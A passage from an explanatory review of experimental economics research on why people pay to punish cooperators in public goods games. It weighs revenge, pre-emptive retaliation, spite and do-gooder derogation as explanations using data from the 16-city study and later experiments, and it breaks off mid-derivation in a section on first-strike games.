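# Why cooperators get punished: revenge, pre-emptive retaliation, spite and do-gooder derogation

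## What does it mean to punish a cooperator, and how common is it?

Antisocial punishment means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who gave at least as much to a common project as the punisher did. Experimental economists study it with the public goods game, in which each member of a group keeps tokens or puts them in a shared project that pays everyone equally. Giving raises the group's total earnings but lowers the giver's own. Some versions add a stage in which members can pay to take tokens from one another. Most of these fines fall on free riders, who give little or nothing and still receive a share of the project's return. But Fu and Putterman (2018), in *When is punishment harmful to cooperation?*, note that a "non-negligible minority" of them falls on cooperators.

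Researchers disagree about why anyone pays to punish a cooperator. Some punishers may want revenge on people who fined them earlier. Some may retaliate in advance against people they expect to fine them. Others may want to harm someone or come out ahead, or may resent group members whose generosity makes everyone else look bad. All of these motives can lead to the same fine on the same person, so telling them apart depends largely on the rules of the game and what each player can see.

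### The game

The standard reference is *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), which describes an experiment run in 16 cities. Four people play ten rounds together, anonymously, over computers. At the start of each round, each player has 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a shared project without knowing the others' choices. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the contributor.

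A player who contributes a token therefore loses a net 0.6 tokens, while the group receives 1.6 in total. Each player earns 32 tokens if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. But a player who cares only about that round's earnings does best by giving nothing, whatever the other three do.

After seeing what each member contributed, each player can assign between zero and ten deduction points to each of the other three. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. Everyone decides at the same time, and nobody learns who punished them. The same groups also play ten rounds without punishment, for comparison.

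Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, writes out the payoffs of this kind of game in general form. With the numbers of the 16-city study, player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

where $g_i$ is what $i$ contributes, $p_{ij}$ is the number of points $i$ assigns to $j$, and $p_{ji}$ the number $j$ assigns to $i$. The opening terms are the tokens $i$ kept plus the return from the project. The last two sums are what $i$ spends on fines and what $i$ loses to other people's fines.

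Suppose players A, B, C and D contribute 20, 16, 10 and 4 tokens. The project then holds 50 tokens and pays each player $0.4 \times 50 = 20$, on top of whatever they kept. D then spends two tokens to punish A.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after D's two points on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| B | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 4 | 36 | 34 |

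Before any punishment, players who contributed more have earned less, so A, who gave the most, has the least. D's two punishment points cost D two tokens and A six, so the group's total falls from 110 to 102. D ends the round poorer, but 20 tokens ahead of A instead of 16. At this rate, each token spent on punishment shifts the difference between punisher and target by two tokens in the punisher's favour. Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out in their review *Punishment* that most laboratory games have this feature, because a fine usually costs the punisher less than the target. Players can therefore use fines to compete, even when the experimenters meant them as a way to enforce cooperation.

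### Compared with whom?

Herrmann and colleagues call a fine antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher, because from the punisher's standpoint such a target has behaved at least as well as the punisher. They call the fine punishment of free riding when the target gave less.

Under this definition, D in the example can only punish antisocially, since everyone else gave more, and A cannot punish antisocially at all. B punishes antisocially by fining A, even though B gave 16 of 20 tokens. If two players both keep all their tokens and then fine each other, both fines count, although neither target is a cooperator in any ordinary sense. Ties also create many opportunities for antisocial punishment, because either player in a tied pair can punish the other antisocially, while only the lower contributor can in an unequal pair. In the study's regressions, roughly 70% of the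 punisher–target observations involve a target who gave at least as much as the punisher.

The main alternative is to compare the target with the group average. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) called fines "perverse" if they tend to lower contributions, and in practice looked for them among fines on high contributors. Fu and Putterman later defined punishment as perverse if the target gave at least the group average, and normal otherwise.

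The average contribution in the example is 12.5 tokens. Of the twelve possible punisher–target pairs, ten get the same classification under both definitions and two do not. If A fines B, the fine is perverse but not antisocial, because B gave more than the average but less than A. If D fines C, the fine is antisocial but not perverse, because C gave more than D but less than the average.

The difference affects how much targets contribute afterward. In their *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman reanalyzed the 16-city data to estimate how a target's contribution changed from one round to the next for each token others spent punishing them.

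| Pair in the example | Target compared with the punisher | Target compared with the group average | Change in the target's next contribution, per token spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fines D | gave less | below | +0.62 |
| D fines C | gave the same or more | below | +0.23 |
| A fines B | gave less | at or above | −0.06 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| D fines A | gave the same or more | at or above | −0.37 |

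So some of what counts as antisocial punishment is followed by higher contributions, when the people punished were giving less than the group average. Fu and Putterman found that, overall, comparing the target with the group average predicts damage to cooperation better than comparing the target with the punisher. This makes sense because, under the rules, targets don't know who fined them but do know whether their own contribution was high or low for the group.

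These estimates need care because people who give more than their group tend to lower their contributions towards the average whether or not anyone fines them. When Fu and Putterman added the target's rank in the group to a simpler linear regression, the estimated effects were small but still clearly negative, at −0.15 for antisocial punishment and −0.20 for perverse punishment.

It makes little difference whether cities are compared by the share of punishment that is antisocial or the share that is perverse. The two shares have a rank correlation of 0.93 across the 16 sites, and both point to much the same places as cooperative.

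### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,120 university undergraduates. To make the groups in different cities more comparable, they chose participants who were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds and mostly did not know one another. Participants in every city played by the same rules for real money.

They found antisocial punishment in all 16 participant pools, but the amount varied widely. Boston had hardly any. Students there spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had, 0.96 on someone who had given up to 10 less, and very little on people who had given as much or more. Muscat had the most antisocial punishment, and in some of the pools near that end of the ranking, students punished people who had matched or exceeded their contributions as harshly as they punished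 free riders. Punishment of free riders varied much less between cities. After controls for the size of the gap in contributions, the round and the students' backgrounds, the differences between cities were highly significant for antisocial punishment but only marginally significant for free-rider punishment ($p = 0.059$).

The next table lists cities from most to least antisocial punishment, with mean contributions out of 20 tokens. The last column is the difference between the other two.

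| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
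| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston. When punishment was available, contributions in Boston rose to 90% of the endowment, while those in Muscat stayed the same. Athens had the lowest contributions, at 29%. Across the 16 pools, the rank correlation between mean antisocial punishment and mean contribution was −0.90, and the correlation between antisocial punishment and the improvement that punishment brought was −0.76. In five of the pools, the punishment stage produced no significant change in cooperation. Comparable earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, which is probably why economists had paid little attention to fines on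 cooperators.

A correlation across 16 cities does not establish that antisocial punishment causes low contributions. Pools that later spent heavily on antisocial punishment were already contributing less in the first round, before anyone had been fined (a rank correlation of −0.78), which suggests that some of the influence runs the other way or that both have a common cause. So Herrmann and colleagues also compared 273 individual groups, holding first-round contributions constant. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment went with 2.2 fewer tokens of average contribution over the remaining nine rounds. When they compared groups only within the same city, the difference fell to 1.3 tokens but remained statistically significant. Something about the cities accounts for a good part of the relationship, but the pattern also holds among groups of students in the same city.

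Antisocial punishment also seems to make punishing low contributors less effective. In most cities, below-average contributors gave more after being fined, but the increase was much smaller where antisocial punishment was common (a rank correlation of −0.87). One possible reason is that free riders who expect fines for giving a lot as well as for giving a little have less to gain by giving more. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some places may feel less shame when fined for a low contribution.

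Even where antisocial punishment is uncommon, it can cancel much of the benefit of punishment. Cinyabuguma and colleagues looked at a ten-round experiment in which players had 10 experimental dollars a round and paid 25 cents for each dollar they removed from another player's earnings. Players fined at least one other member in 45.5% of rounds. Contributions rose from 4.75 to 6.93 dollars, but the fines used up the gain, and average earnings were 12.52 dollars, compared with 12.85 in groups that could not punish. A fifth less punishment would have closed that gap, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated that roughly a fifth of punishment fell on high contributors.

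### Why it is a puzzle

D spent two tokens to punish A, the group member who had done the most for D. A's contribution of 20 tokens had brought D eight tokens, more than a fifth of D's earnings that round.

Self-interest can justify a fine in this game only if the target responds by giving more. Each extra token from the target is worth 0.4 to the punisher, so a fine that costs one token has to bring in 2.5 extra tokens over the rest of the game to break even. A fine in the last round cannot bring in any. An earlier fine against a free rider might just break even. At the +0.62 that Fu and Putterman estimated, the punisher recovers about a quarter of the cost in the next round, so the improvement would need to last around four rounds. Fining A cannot bring in more tokens because A is already giving everything and can only give the same or less. Taken at face value, the −0.37 estimate means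 that D's two points lead A to give about 0.7 tokens less in the next round, which costs D another 0.3.

The usual explanation for punishing free riders doesn't apply here either. People will pay to fine a free rider even when they gain nothing by it, and Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to anger at unfairness and being exploited. But A has not exploited anyone, and if anything, D has exploited A.

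Mistakes could explain a little of the punishment of cooperators. Players in this game can only take tokens away at the punishment stage, so any mistake there results in a fine for somebody, sometimes a cooperator. But mistakes probably don't explain why cooperators were punished so much more in Muscat than in Boston, since the rules were the same in every city and the students were similar.

### The list of motives

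Thöni traces the list of explanations back to a footnote in a paper that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000. They had asked their participants about the experiment afterwards, and the footnote gives five possible reasons for fining people who contribute more than average:

- random error;
- a very high standard, so that a generous player finds even an above-average contribution too small (antisocial only if the yardstick is the group average);
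- relative-payoff spite, the wish to earn more than the others;
- pre-emptive retaliation by free riders who expect the cooperators to fine them;
- revenge, by players who received fines in the previous round and guess that cooperators imposed them.

By 2004, Cinyabuguma and colleagues were emphasizing retaliation, but they also argued that most subject pools contain a few people aggressive enough to change how a whole group fares. The second argument concerns who punishes and doesn't explain their motives.

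In 2008 Herrmann and colleagues named revenge as a likely explanation in most of their pools, on the evidence that players punished more antisocially after receiving fines themselves. They did not think it was the only one, and their discussion added several candidates:

- encouragement, meant to push a decent contributor into giving still more (in most pools antisocial fines were in fact smaller the more the target had given);
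- a taste for dominance or a competitive personality, close relatives of relative-payoff spite;
- do-gooder derogation, in which low contributors punish high contributors for showing them up;
- suspicion of people who seem too generous;
- conformity, which leads players to punish anyone who departs from what the group does, in either direction;
- hostility to outsiders, since the players were strangers and people may retaliate when an outsider fines them.

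Thöni, who worked on the 16-city study, later wrote that its design could not separate these motives and that, as of 2013, no experiment had explored them systematically. He also proposed another motive, inequality aversion, which is a dislike of earning less than others and, more weakly, of earning more. A player who pays to fine a free rider becomes poorer than the cooperators who fined no one, and may fine them too to avoid earning less than they do.

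## Is it revenge for earlier punishment?

Players in the 16-city experiment never learned who had fined them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess. In the earlier example, D gave 4 tokens while A gave 20, B gave 16 and C gave 10. Suppose somebody fines D at the end of the round and D wants revenge. People mostly fine those who give less than they do, so D suspects A and B, who gave the most. In the next round D pays to take tokens from the highest contributors, and the experimenters record a free rider punishing a cooperator.

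This guess would be a good one in Boston. Based on what students there spent punishing people who had given less than they had, A and B together would account for about 85% of the fines D receives, and C for the other 15%. The guess might be worse elsewhere. Revenge can explain the punishment of cooperators only if people want to hit back and have some reason to blame the people who gave most.

### The test in the 16 cities

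Herrmann and colleagues tested for revenge by checking whether players punished more antisocially after a round in which they had received fines. In outline, they estimated

$$p_{ij,t} = \alpha + \beta\, r_{i,t-1} + \gamma\, g_{i,t} + \delta\, g_{j,t} + \dots$$

for pairs in which the target $j$ gave at least as much as the punisher $i$. Here $p$ and $g$ again stand for punishment points and contributions, $t$ is the round, and $r_{i,t-1}$ is the punishment $i$ received in the round before. The contributions have to be in the equation because free riders receive more fines than other people and may also punish cooperators for unrelated reasons. If players take revenge, $\beta$ should be positive.

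Across all the pools together, $\beta$ is positive and highly significant. When each city is estimated separately, $\beta$ is positive in 15 of the 16 pools. It is clearly significant ($p < 0.01$) in seven of these, weakly significant in two, and indistinguishable from zero in six. In the remaining pool it is negative but also indistinguishable from zero. If positive and negative estimates were equally likely, at least 15 of 16 would be positive less than once in 3,000 tries, so there is some connection between receiving fines and punishing cooperators afterwards.

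In *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (Suleiman and Samid, 2021), only two of the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul, showed signs of revenge that reached the usual 5% threshold. The other five clear results came from Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where contributions were high and antisocial punishment was uncommon. This fits poorly with the revenge account, because we would expect the clearest signs of revenge where people punished cooperators most.

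Suleiman and Samid conclude that the revenge explanation might be valid for only two cities. That seems too strong, because a result may miss the threshold just because the sample is small. Samara (152 participants) and Seoul (84) were the two largest of the eight pools, and none of the other six had more than 68. But sample size can't fully explain the results, since Boston met the threshold with 56.

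Perhaps free riders in some cities had less reason to blame cooperators. In *Who Punishes?*, Andrews used the same data to model how the chance of a fine depends on the city and on what the punisher and the target gave. The last two columns of the table below come from that model's estimates, which are rough because the model fits straight lines and the margins of error for single cities are wide.

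| City | Participants | Clearly more antisocial punishment after receiving fines? | Chance that someone who gave 0 fines another who gave 0 | Chance that someone who gave 20 fines one who gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 52 | no | 27% | 59% |
| Athens | 44 | no | 47% | 57% |
| Riyadh | 48 | no | 31% | 41% |
| Samara | 152 | yes | 36% | 74% |
| Minsk | 68 | no | 11% | 63% |
| Istanbul | 64 | no | 20% | 92% |
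| Seoul | 84 | yes | 31% | 85% |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 44 | no | 28% | 64% |
| Boston | 56 | yes | 4% | 78% |

In Athens, players who gave nothing were almost as likely as full contributors to fine another player who gave nothing, and low contributors were much more common there. A free rider in Athens who blamed the cooperators for a fine would therefore often have been wrong. That might explain the weak results in Athens and Riyadh, but not those in Istanbul or Minsk, where full contributors were several times more likely than free riders to fine a free rider. Players in those two cities still did not clearly punish cooperators more after receiving fines.

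Andrews estimates that, on average across the cities, a free rider who had given nothing had about a 5% chance of fining someone who gave 10 tokens and a 23% chance of fining someone who gave 20. Revenge against the most likely punisher would produce that increase, though other motives would too. But the same player had a 34% chance of fining someone else who had given nothing, and that person is usually the least likely to have imposed the earlier fine. Revenge on a guessed culprit can explain this only in groups where nearly everyone gave nothing, because then the culprit had to be another free rider.

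$\beta$ also measures how punishment changes from one round to the next, so it gives little evidence of how much antisocial punishment there would be without any fines to avenge. According to Suleiman and Samid's count, 79% of the participants in Muscat punished someone who had given at least as much as they did, compared with 14% in Boston. If most people in a pool punish cooperators anyway, revenge may add to the total without accounting for much of it. On the other hand, the regression goes back only one round, so it would miss part of the effect of a longer grudge.

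### The same correlation without revenge

A positive $\beta$ can arise without anyone wanting revenge. Suppose half of the groups in a city are hostile and half are calm. In the hostile groups, each player receives a fine in half of the rounds and, independently, fines a cooperator in half of the rounds. In the calm groups, each of these happens in one round out of ten, also independently. When all the players are pooled, they fine cooperators 43% of the time after receiving a fine and 24% of the time otherwise, solely because the pool mixes two kinds of group.

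A quarrelsome player can create the same pattern by giving very little, being fined for it, and punishing cooperators for reasons unrelated to the fines. Controlling for contributions removes only part of this problem, because the fines a player received last round depend on what that player gave last round, and the controls that Herrmann and colleagues describe are for contributions in the current round.

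A better test would check whether the same person punishes cooperators more after a round in which they were fined than after one in which they weren't. Herrmann and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run this test. Even if it found such a difference, the motive might not be revenge, since someone who has just been fined has more reason to expect another fine and may be trying to strike first. Experimenters could learn more by imposing some fines at random, which would at least rule out the possibility that quarrelsome players both attract fines by giving little and punish cooperators.

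### Changing the groups

Suleiman and Samid tried a different approach with 192 students at the University of Haifa. The payoffs and the price of punishment were the same as in the 16-city study. In one condition, 72 students stayed in the same groups of four for all six rounds with punishment. In the other, 120 students joined a new group every round and did not meet the same people again, so they could not take revenge on the person who had fined them. If antisocial punishment is mainly revenge, there should have been much less of it in the changing groups.

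Students spent about as much on punishing cooperators in the changing groups as in the fixed ones ($p = 0.11$ for the difference), and they spent considerably more on punishing free riders (1.29 tokens per opportunity, compared with 0.72). Suleiman and Samid also ran a regression much like the one above. The estimate of $\beta$ was not distinguishable from zero in either the fixed groups (−0.06, standard error 0.07) or the changing groups (0.08, standard error 0.05).

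The result for the fixed groups is harder to reconcile with the revenge account, because revenge ought to work in those groups. The comparison between conditions is weaker evidence. All the students in a changing-groups session mixed with each other, so each session counts as a single observation, and there were only five.

Angry people also don't always retaliate against the person who punished them. In the changing groups, students who had received more fines punished free riders more in the next round (coefficient 0.13, $p < 0.01$), even though those free riders could not have been the people who fined them. Perhaps they were taking out their anger on the people in their new group, or perhaps they had learned from the fines that people in this game punish low contributions. If some of this punishment is displaced revenge, changing the groups doesn't remove revenge from the experiment.

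One detail in the Haifa data favours revenge. In the fixed groups, but not in the changing ones, students punished a cooperator more heavily the more that cooperator's contribution exceeded their own. This is what we would expect if students were guessing who had fined them, because a high contribution is a clue to that only if the group stays together. Even then it was a poor clue, because the screen shuffled the other members' contributions every round, so nobody could follow one person through the game. The pattern could also come from resentment of a generous person, building up over several rounds with the same people.

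Suleiman and Samid suggest that much so-called antisocial punishment comes from people who punish both those who give more than they do and those who give less. In Haifa, only 3% of students in the fixed groups and 5% in the changing groups punished cooperators alone, while more than a third in each condition punished in both directions. Across the 16 cities, 82 of the 1,120 participants punished only cooperators and 395 punished in both directions. The two-way punishers in Haifa gave up to half of their tokens on average and spent about as much on punishing free riders as on punishing cooperators. Suleiman and Samid call them "norm-keepers" and theorise that they object to any departure from their own level of giving, though they say a dislike of inequality could also explain the behaviour.

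Given these numbers, the typical punisher of cooperators is probably not a free rider taking revenge, but revenge is still a possible motive. Someone who gives 10 tokens can be fined by people who gave 20 and resent it as much as a free rider would. A player who doesn't know who fined them might also retaliate by fining everyone.

Being fined seems to make people more willing to punish in general, and only part of the extra punishment falls on cooperators. In Zurich, players punished nobody in 73% of cases when they had not been fined in the previous round, and in 47% of cases when they had. The share who punished only cooperators rose by 14 percentage points after a fine, which looks like revenge, but the share who punished only free riders also rose, by 10 points. In Haifa, the share who punished nobody fell from 68% to 48% after a fine, while the share who punished only free riders rose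 by 7 points and the share who punished both cooperators and free riders rose by 8. These are raw percentages that don't control for what anyone contributed.

### Punishment with nothing to avenge

Players have no earlier fine to avenge in the first round of a game or in a one-round game, so antisocial punishment there must have another explanation. Researchers can still use one-round games to test whether people will pay to hurt someone who has hurt them in another way, and whether they do so for revenge or to end up equal.

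Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, tried to separate these two desires. They recruited 4,912 people in the United States through an online labour market and paired them for a single game. One player could steal 20 cents from the other. The victim could then buy up to four punishment points at 5 cents each. Each point took 15 cents from the partner for some victims (a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3) and 5 cents for others (1:1). The starting amounts varied so that a victim could end up ahead of, level with or behind the thief.

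Suppose the thief finishes 20 cents ahead. At 1:3, the thief loses three times what the victim spends, so each point closes the gap by 10 cents and two points make the players equal. At 1:1, both players lose the same amount, so the gap stays at 20 cents whatever the victim spends. A victim who only wants equality therefore has no reason to punish at 1:1, while a victim who wants the thief to suffer does.

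| | Punished at 1:1 | Punished at 1:3 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner did not steal | 3% | 4% |
| Partner stole, victim not behind | 6% | 19% |
| Partner stole, victim behind | 10% | 34% |

At both prices, people were more likely to punish a partner who had stolen than one who had not. Some paid to punish even when it couldn't narrow the gap between them and their partner, or when they weren't behind. Bone and Raihani take this as evidence of revenge, but they also found evidence of a desire for equality. At 1:3, victims punished more often when the theft had left them behind, and those who did most often chose the amount that made the players exactly equal. When they weren't behind, punishers mostly chose the harshest fine available, which fits revenge but also a wish to come out ahead.

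Victims who were level with or ahead of the thief had no disadvantage to remove, yet they punished about three times as often at 1:3 as at 1:1. Some of the overall increase at 1:3 is therefore probably a response to price, because harming the thief costs a vengeful person less at that ratio. This makes the exact matching of fines to gaps better evidence for the equality motive than the difference in rates.

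The evidence on revenge is mixed. In a similar game, Raihani and McAuliffe found in 2012 that theft provoked punishment only when it left the victim with less money than the thief. Bone and Raihani suggest two possible reasons why their own result differed, but they tested neither. Victims in their game dropped from $1.10 to $0.90, which may have felt like a bigger loss than the drop from $0.70 to $0.50 in the earlier game. The earlier study also included people from both India and the United States.

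The first row of the table is the most relevant to cooperators. Partners who didn't steal had given the other player nothing to avenge and had not left them behind, yet 3–4% of players paid to punish them. Players who wanted to get ahead should have done this more at 1:3 than at 1:1, because a 1:1 fine costs both players the same amount, but the two rates were about the same. Bone and Raihani say mistakes or misunderstandings might be responsible. If so, a few percent is a reasonable allowance for error in similar experiments, at least among online workers in the United States. Cooperators in Athens and Muscat were punished far more than this.

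### When players know who fined them

Some experiments let people strike back directly at the person who punished them. In Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, cooperators punished free riders less when the free riders could respond. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair had also found in 2007 that the threat of counter-punishment can deter punishers. This is indirect evidence about motive, since cooperators would have little reason to hold back unless they expected free riders to want revenge. In a 2004 working paper on his experiment, Nikiforakis reported that cooperators were as reluctant to punish among strangers as in fixed groups. Strangers have little to gain from a reputation for hitting back, so players apparently expected revenge even from people who wouldn't benefit from it.

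Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, observed retaliation directly and asked people how they felt before they acted. In their two-player game, the first player can give up 50 points, which become 300 points for the second. The second then returns 150 points (an equal split of the gain), 50 points or nothing. After that, the first player can spend points to punish the second, the second can strike back, and they continue in turn until one of them stops or has no points left. Each point spent removes four from the other player. The game ends if the first player refuses to give, so a second player who strikes back is punishing a cooperator.

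In the version with punishment, 136 students played twice, with a different partner each time. First players punished in 68% of the cases where they got back less than an equal split. Of the second players who then had to decide whether to retaliate, 40% did. They had accepted a large gift, returned little or nothing, and then paid to punish the giver for punishing them.

Second players weren't retaliating just to catch up, since seven of the thirteen who had at least as many points as their punisher still retaliated. Retaliating didn't help them get further ahead either, though they may not have expected this. First players often responded with more fines, and with those included, second players lost about one point for every point they removed. They were also no more likely to retaliate after a large fine than after a small one.

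Anger by itself didn't predict who would retaliate. Among second players who reported above-median anger, 45% retaliated, compared with 36% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guilt made more difference, with only 15% of those who felt guilty retaliating, compared with 65% of those who did not. Every player who was angry but didn't feel guilty retaliated, and nobody who felt both did. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that many free riders feel the urge to retaliate and that guilt restrains some of them.

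The desire to hit back at a cooperator is real, and it was common in this game. The weaker part of the revenge account of anonymous games is therefore the guess about who did the punishing. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, link retaliation to what people believe about the punisher's reasons. Players in the 16-city experiment had to guess those reasons too, because they could not tell a fine meant to enforce cooperation from one meant to hurt. In a participant pool where fines fell on high and low contributors alike, a free rider could reasonably have suspected that a fine was meant to hurt.

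## Is it a strike against people expected to punish?

A free rider can often predict being fined. In the earlier example, D gave 4 tokens while A gave 20 and B gave 16, and D sees these numbers before anyone punishes. If D expects A and B to fine low contributors, D may fine A and B in the same round, which would be pre-emptive retaliation.

Pre-emptive retaliation could explain some fines that revenge can't, because players with nothing to avenge can still expect to be fined. The students in Haifa who joined a new group every round could have expected fines from people they had never met, which might be why changing the groups made so little difference.

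### Why the strike doesn't prevent the fine

The word "pre-emptive" suggests that D stops A from punishing. D can't do this in the standard game, because everyone assigns deduction points at the same time. The fine also doesn't reduce how much A can punish in later rounds, since A starts the next round with 20 new tokens.

D's fine can still do two things. It can repay A in advance, if D wants A to suffer for a fine that D is sure is on its way. It can also offset the effect of A's fine on their relative earnings. Before punishment, D has 36 tokens and A has 20. Suppose D expects three points from A, which would cost A three tokens and D nine. If D does nothing, D's lead falls from 16 tokens to 10. If D assigns A three points as well, D ends with 24 tokens and A with 8, and the lead is 16 again. Leaving out the other players' fines,

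$$\pi_D - \pi_A = 16 + 2\,(p_{DA} - p_{AD})$$

so D keeps the original lead by matching however many points A assigns. D pays three tokens for this and gets none of the lost nine back.

With a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:1, D could still retaliate against A but could no longer protect the lead. Neither purpose is self-defence in the ordinary sense, which would require a game in which punishing first stops the other person from punishing.

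### Punishment plans for every case

In most experiments, players respond only to the contributions the others actually make, so researchers can't see how they would have treated a different group. Cheung (2011), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, avoided this problem by using the strategy method, in which people decide in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise.

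With four players and 21 possible contributions, each person would have had to choose 27,783 fines. Cheung therefore used groups of three, gave each player six tokens and allowed contributions of 0, 2, 4 or 6. That left ten combinations of what the other two might have given, and each player chose two fines for each combination. Each token in the project returned half a token to each member. A player could assign each of the others up to three points, and each point took three times as much from the target as it cost the punisher.

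The 123 participants, all students at an Australian university, first made their own contributions and then filled in twenty punishment choices. The computer carried out the choices for the case that matched what the other two members had actually given, so any of the ten cases could be the one that cost real money. Students played this game once and learned nothing about anyone else's behaviour until the session ended, which rules out revenge and reputation as motives.

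About half of the students (61) punished in at least one case, and 34 punished antisocially in at least one. The size of a fine depended mostly on how much less the target had contributed than the punisher, and each token of difference added about 0.09 points. Each token the third player gave added about 0.03 points. Cheung suggests that punishers may have wanted to repay that player's generosity by paying more of the cost of disciplining a low contributor.

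When the target had given more than the punisher, each extra token the target gave reduced the fine by about 0.02 points. Among students who gave nothing, whose fines are all antisocial by definition, the reduction was about 0.03 points per token. The targeting slope (how much the punishment a member receives changes with their contribution) was slightly negative for these punishers. Cheung therefore concludes that antisocial punishers weren't aiming specifically at high contributors, as they would have been if they resented do-gooders.

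Among the half of the students who had first played a version without punishment, the slope for targets who gave more than the punisher was indistinguishable from zero rather than negative. Students in that half who gave 4 tokens punished full contributors more than they punished others who gave 4. It seems safer to conclude that high contributors received no special treatment overall than that they were punished leniently.

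This finding is also hard to explain as pre-emptive retaliation, the alternative Cheung offers. The students who gave most punished low contributors most heavily, so a student who gave nothing and wanted to hit the person most likely to fine them should have punished a full contributor more than another free rider. Those who gave nothing punished full contributors slightly less. Andrews's estimates for the 16 cities raise the same problem, since free riders there were more likely to fine each other than to fine full contributors. Pre-emptive retaliation can explain these results only if free riders expected fines from everyone, or if they punished without thinking much about who would fine them.

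### What the punishers expected

Cheung measured expectations instead of inferring them from behaviour. After making their punishment choices, students estimated how many points, out of a possible six, they would receive in total from the other two members. They could earn up to one extra token for an accurate estimate. The table gives the average estimate, with the number of students in brackets.

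| Own contribution | Never punished | Punished, but never antisocially | Sometimes punished antisocially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (30) | not possible | 2.90 (10) |
| 2 | 0.92 (12) | 1.00 (4) | 2.42 (12) |
| 4 | 1.33 (12) | 0.82 (11) | 2.00 (8) |
| 6 | 0.50 (8) | 0.67 (12) | 3.50 (4) |
| All | 0.98 (62) | 0.78 (27) | 2.59 (34) |

The first row is Cheung's main evidence. Among students who gave nothing, those who punished expected almost three times as many points as those who didn't ($p = 0.002$). One group had only ten people and the other thirty, but the same difference appears at every level of contribution.

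The row for full contributors is the strangest. Four students gave everything and were willing to fine another student who had also given everything, and they expected more punishment than any other group did. They can't have expected it for giving too little. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these students may have thought that people in such games are nasty whatever anyone gives. If many antisocial punishers believed this, it would explain why their fines were spread so evenly. It would also change the usual story, because most of the antisocial punishers in this experiment had given something, and they differed from the other students in how much hostility they expected.

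Cheung measured the expectations, but the motive is still an inference. People who have just planned to fine others may assume that others are planning the same, so the wish to punish may produce the expectation rather than result from it. Paying for accuracy gives students a reason to report what they believe, but they may still base that belief on their own behaviour. Someone who likes hurting people and assumes that everyone else does too would fall in the right-hand column without fearing anyone. Cheung also asked only for a total, so the data don't show whether students expected the points from a high contributor or a low one. Cheung leaves spite and inequality aversion open as possible motives.

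Fear may also work differently when people choose their responses in advance, as they do under the strategy method, than when they respond to what someone has actually done. Brandts and Charness compared the two approaches in their survey *The strategy versus the direct-response method*. Punishment appears to be substantially lower under the strategy method, but they found no case in which a treatment effect appeared under that method and not when people responded directly. Cheung's experiment, which used the strategy method, may therefore understate how much people punish, but that is not a reason to dismiss the patterns in who punished whom.

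### When the first strike disarms

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, introduced a game in which striking first does protect the striker. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen, and either can press a button within one minute. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can't strike back. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

Neither player can make money by attacking someone who would have held back, so greed is no reason to press the button. A player might still press it out of fear, or out of spite, since a successful striker ends with 1,400 yen and the other player with 500. To separate these motives, Simunovic and colleagues ran a second version in which only one player had a working button. That player had nothing to fear but could still finish ahead of the other by striking. Almost half of the players attacked when both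 could strike, but only one of 26 did when the other player was harmless.

With so few people in the second version, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, but that is still far below a half. Online workers in Bone and Raihani's experiment punished partners who had done nothing to them at about the same rate, one in 26, possibly by mistake. Some players may have held back because hitting a defenceless person feels worse than hitting an armed one, so the comparison doesn't rule out spite, but it suggests that few people in this game would pay to hurt a harmless stranger.

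Fear of this kind can be good arithmetic. Let $c$ be the cost of striking, $L$ the victim's loss and $q$ the chance that the other player strikes, and suppose that when both press, each is faster half the time. Holding back then loses $qL$ on average. Striking loses $c$ if the other player holds back and $(c+L)/2$ on average if they don't. Striking is the better bet when

$$q > \frac{2c}{c+L}$$

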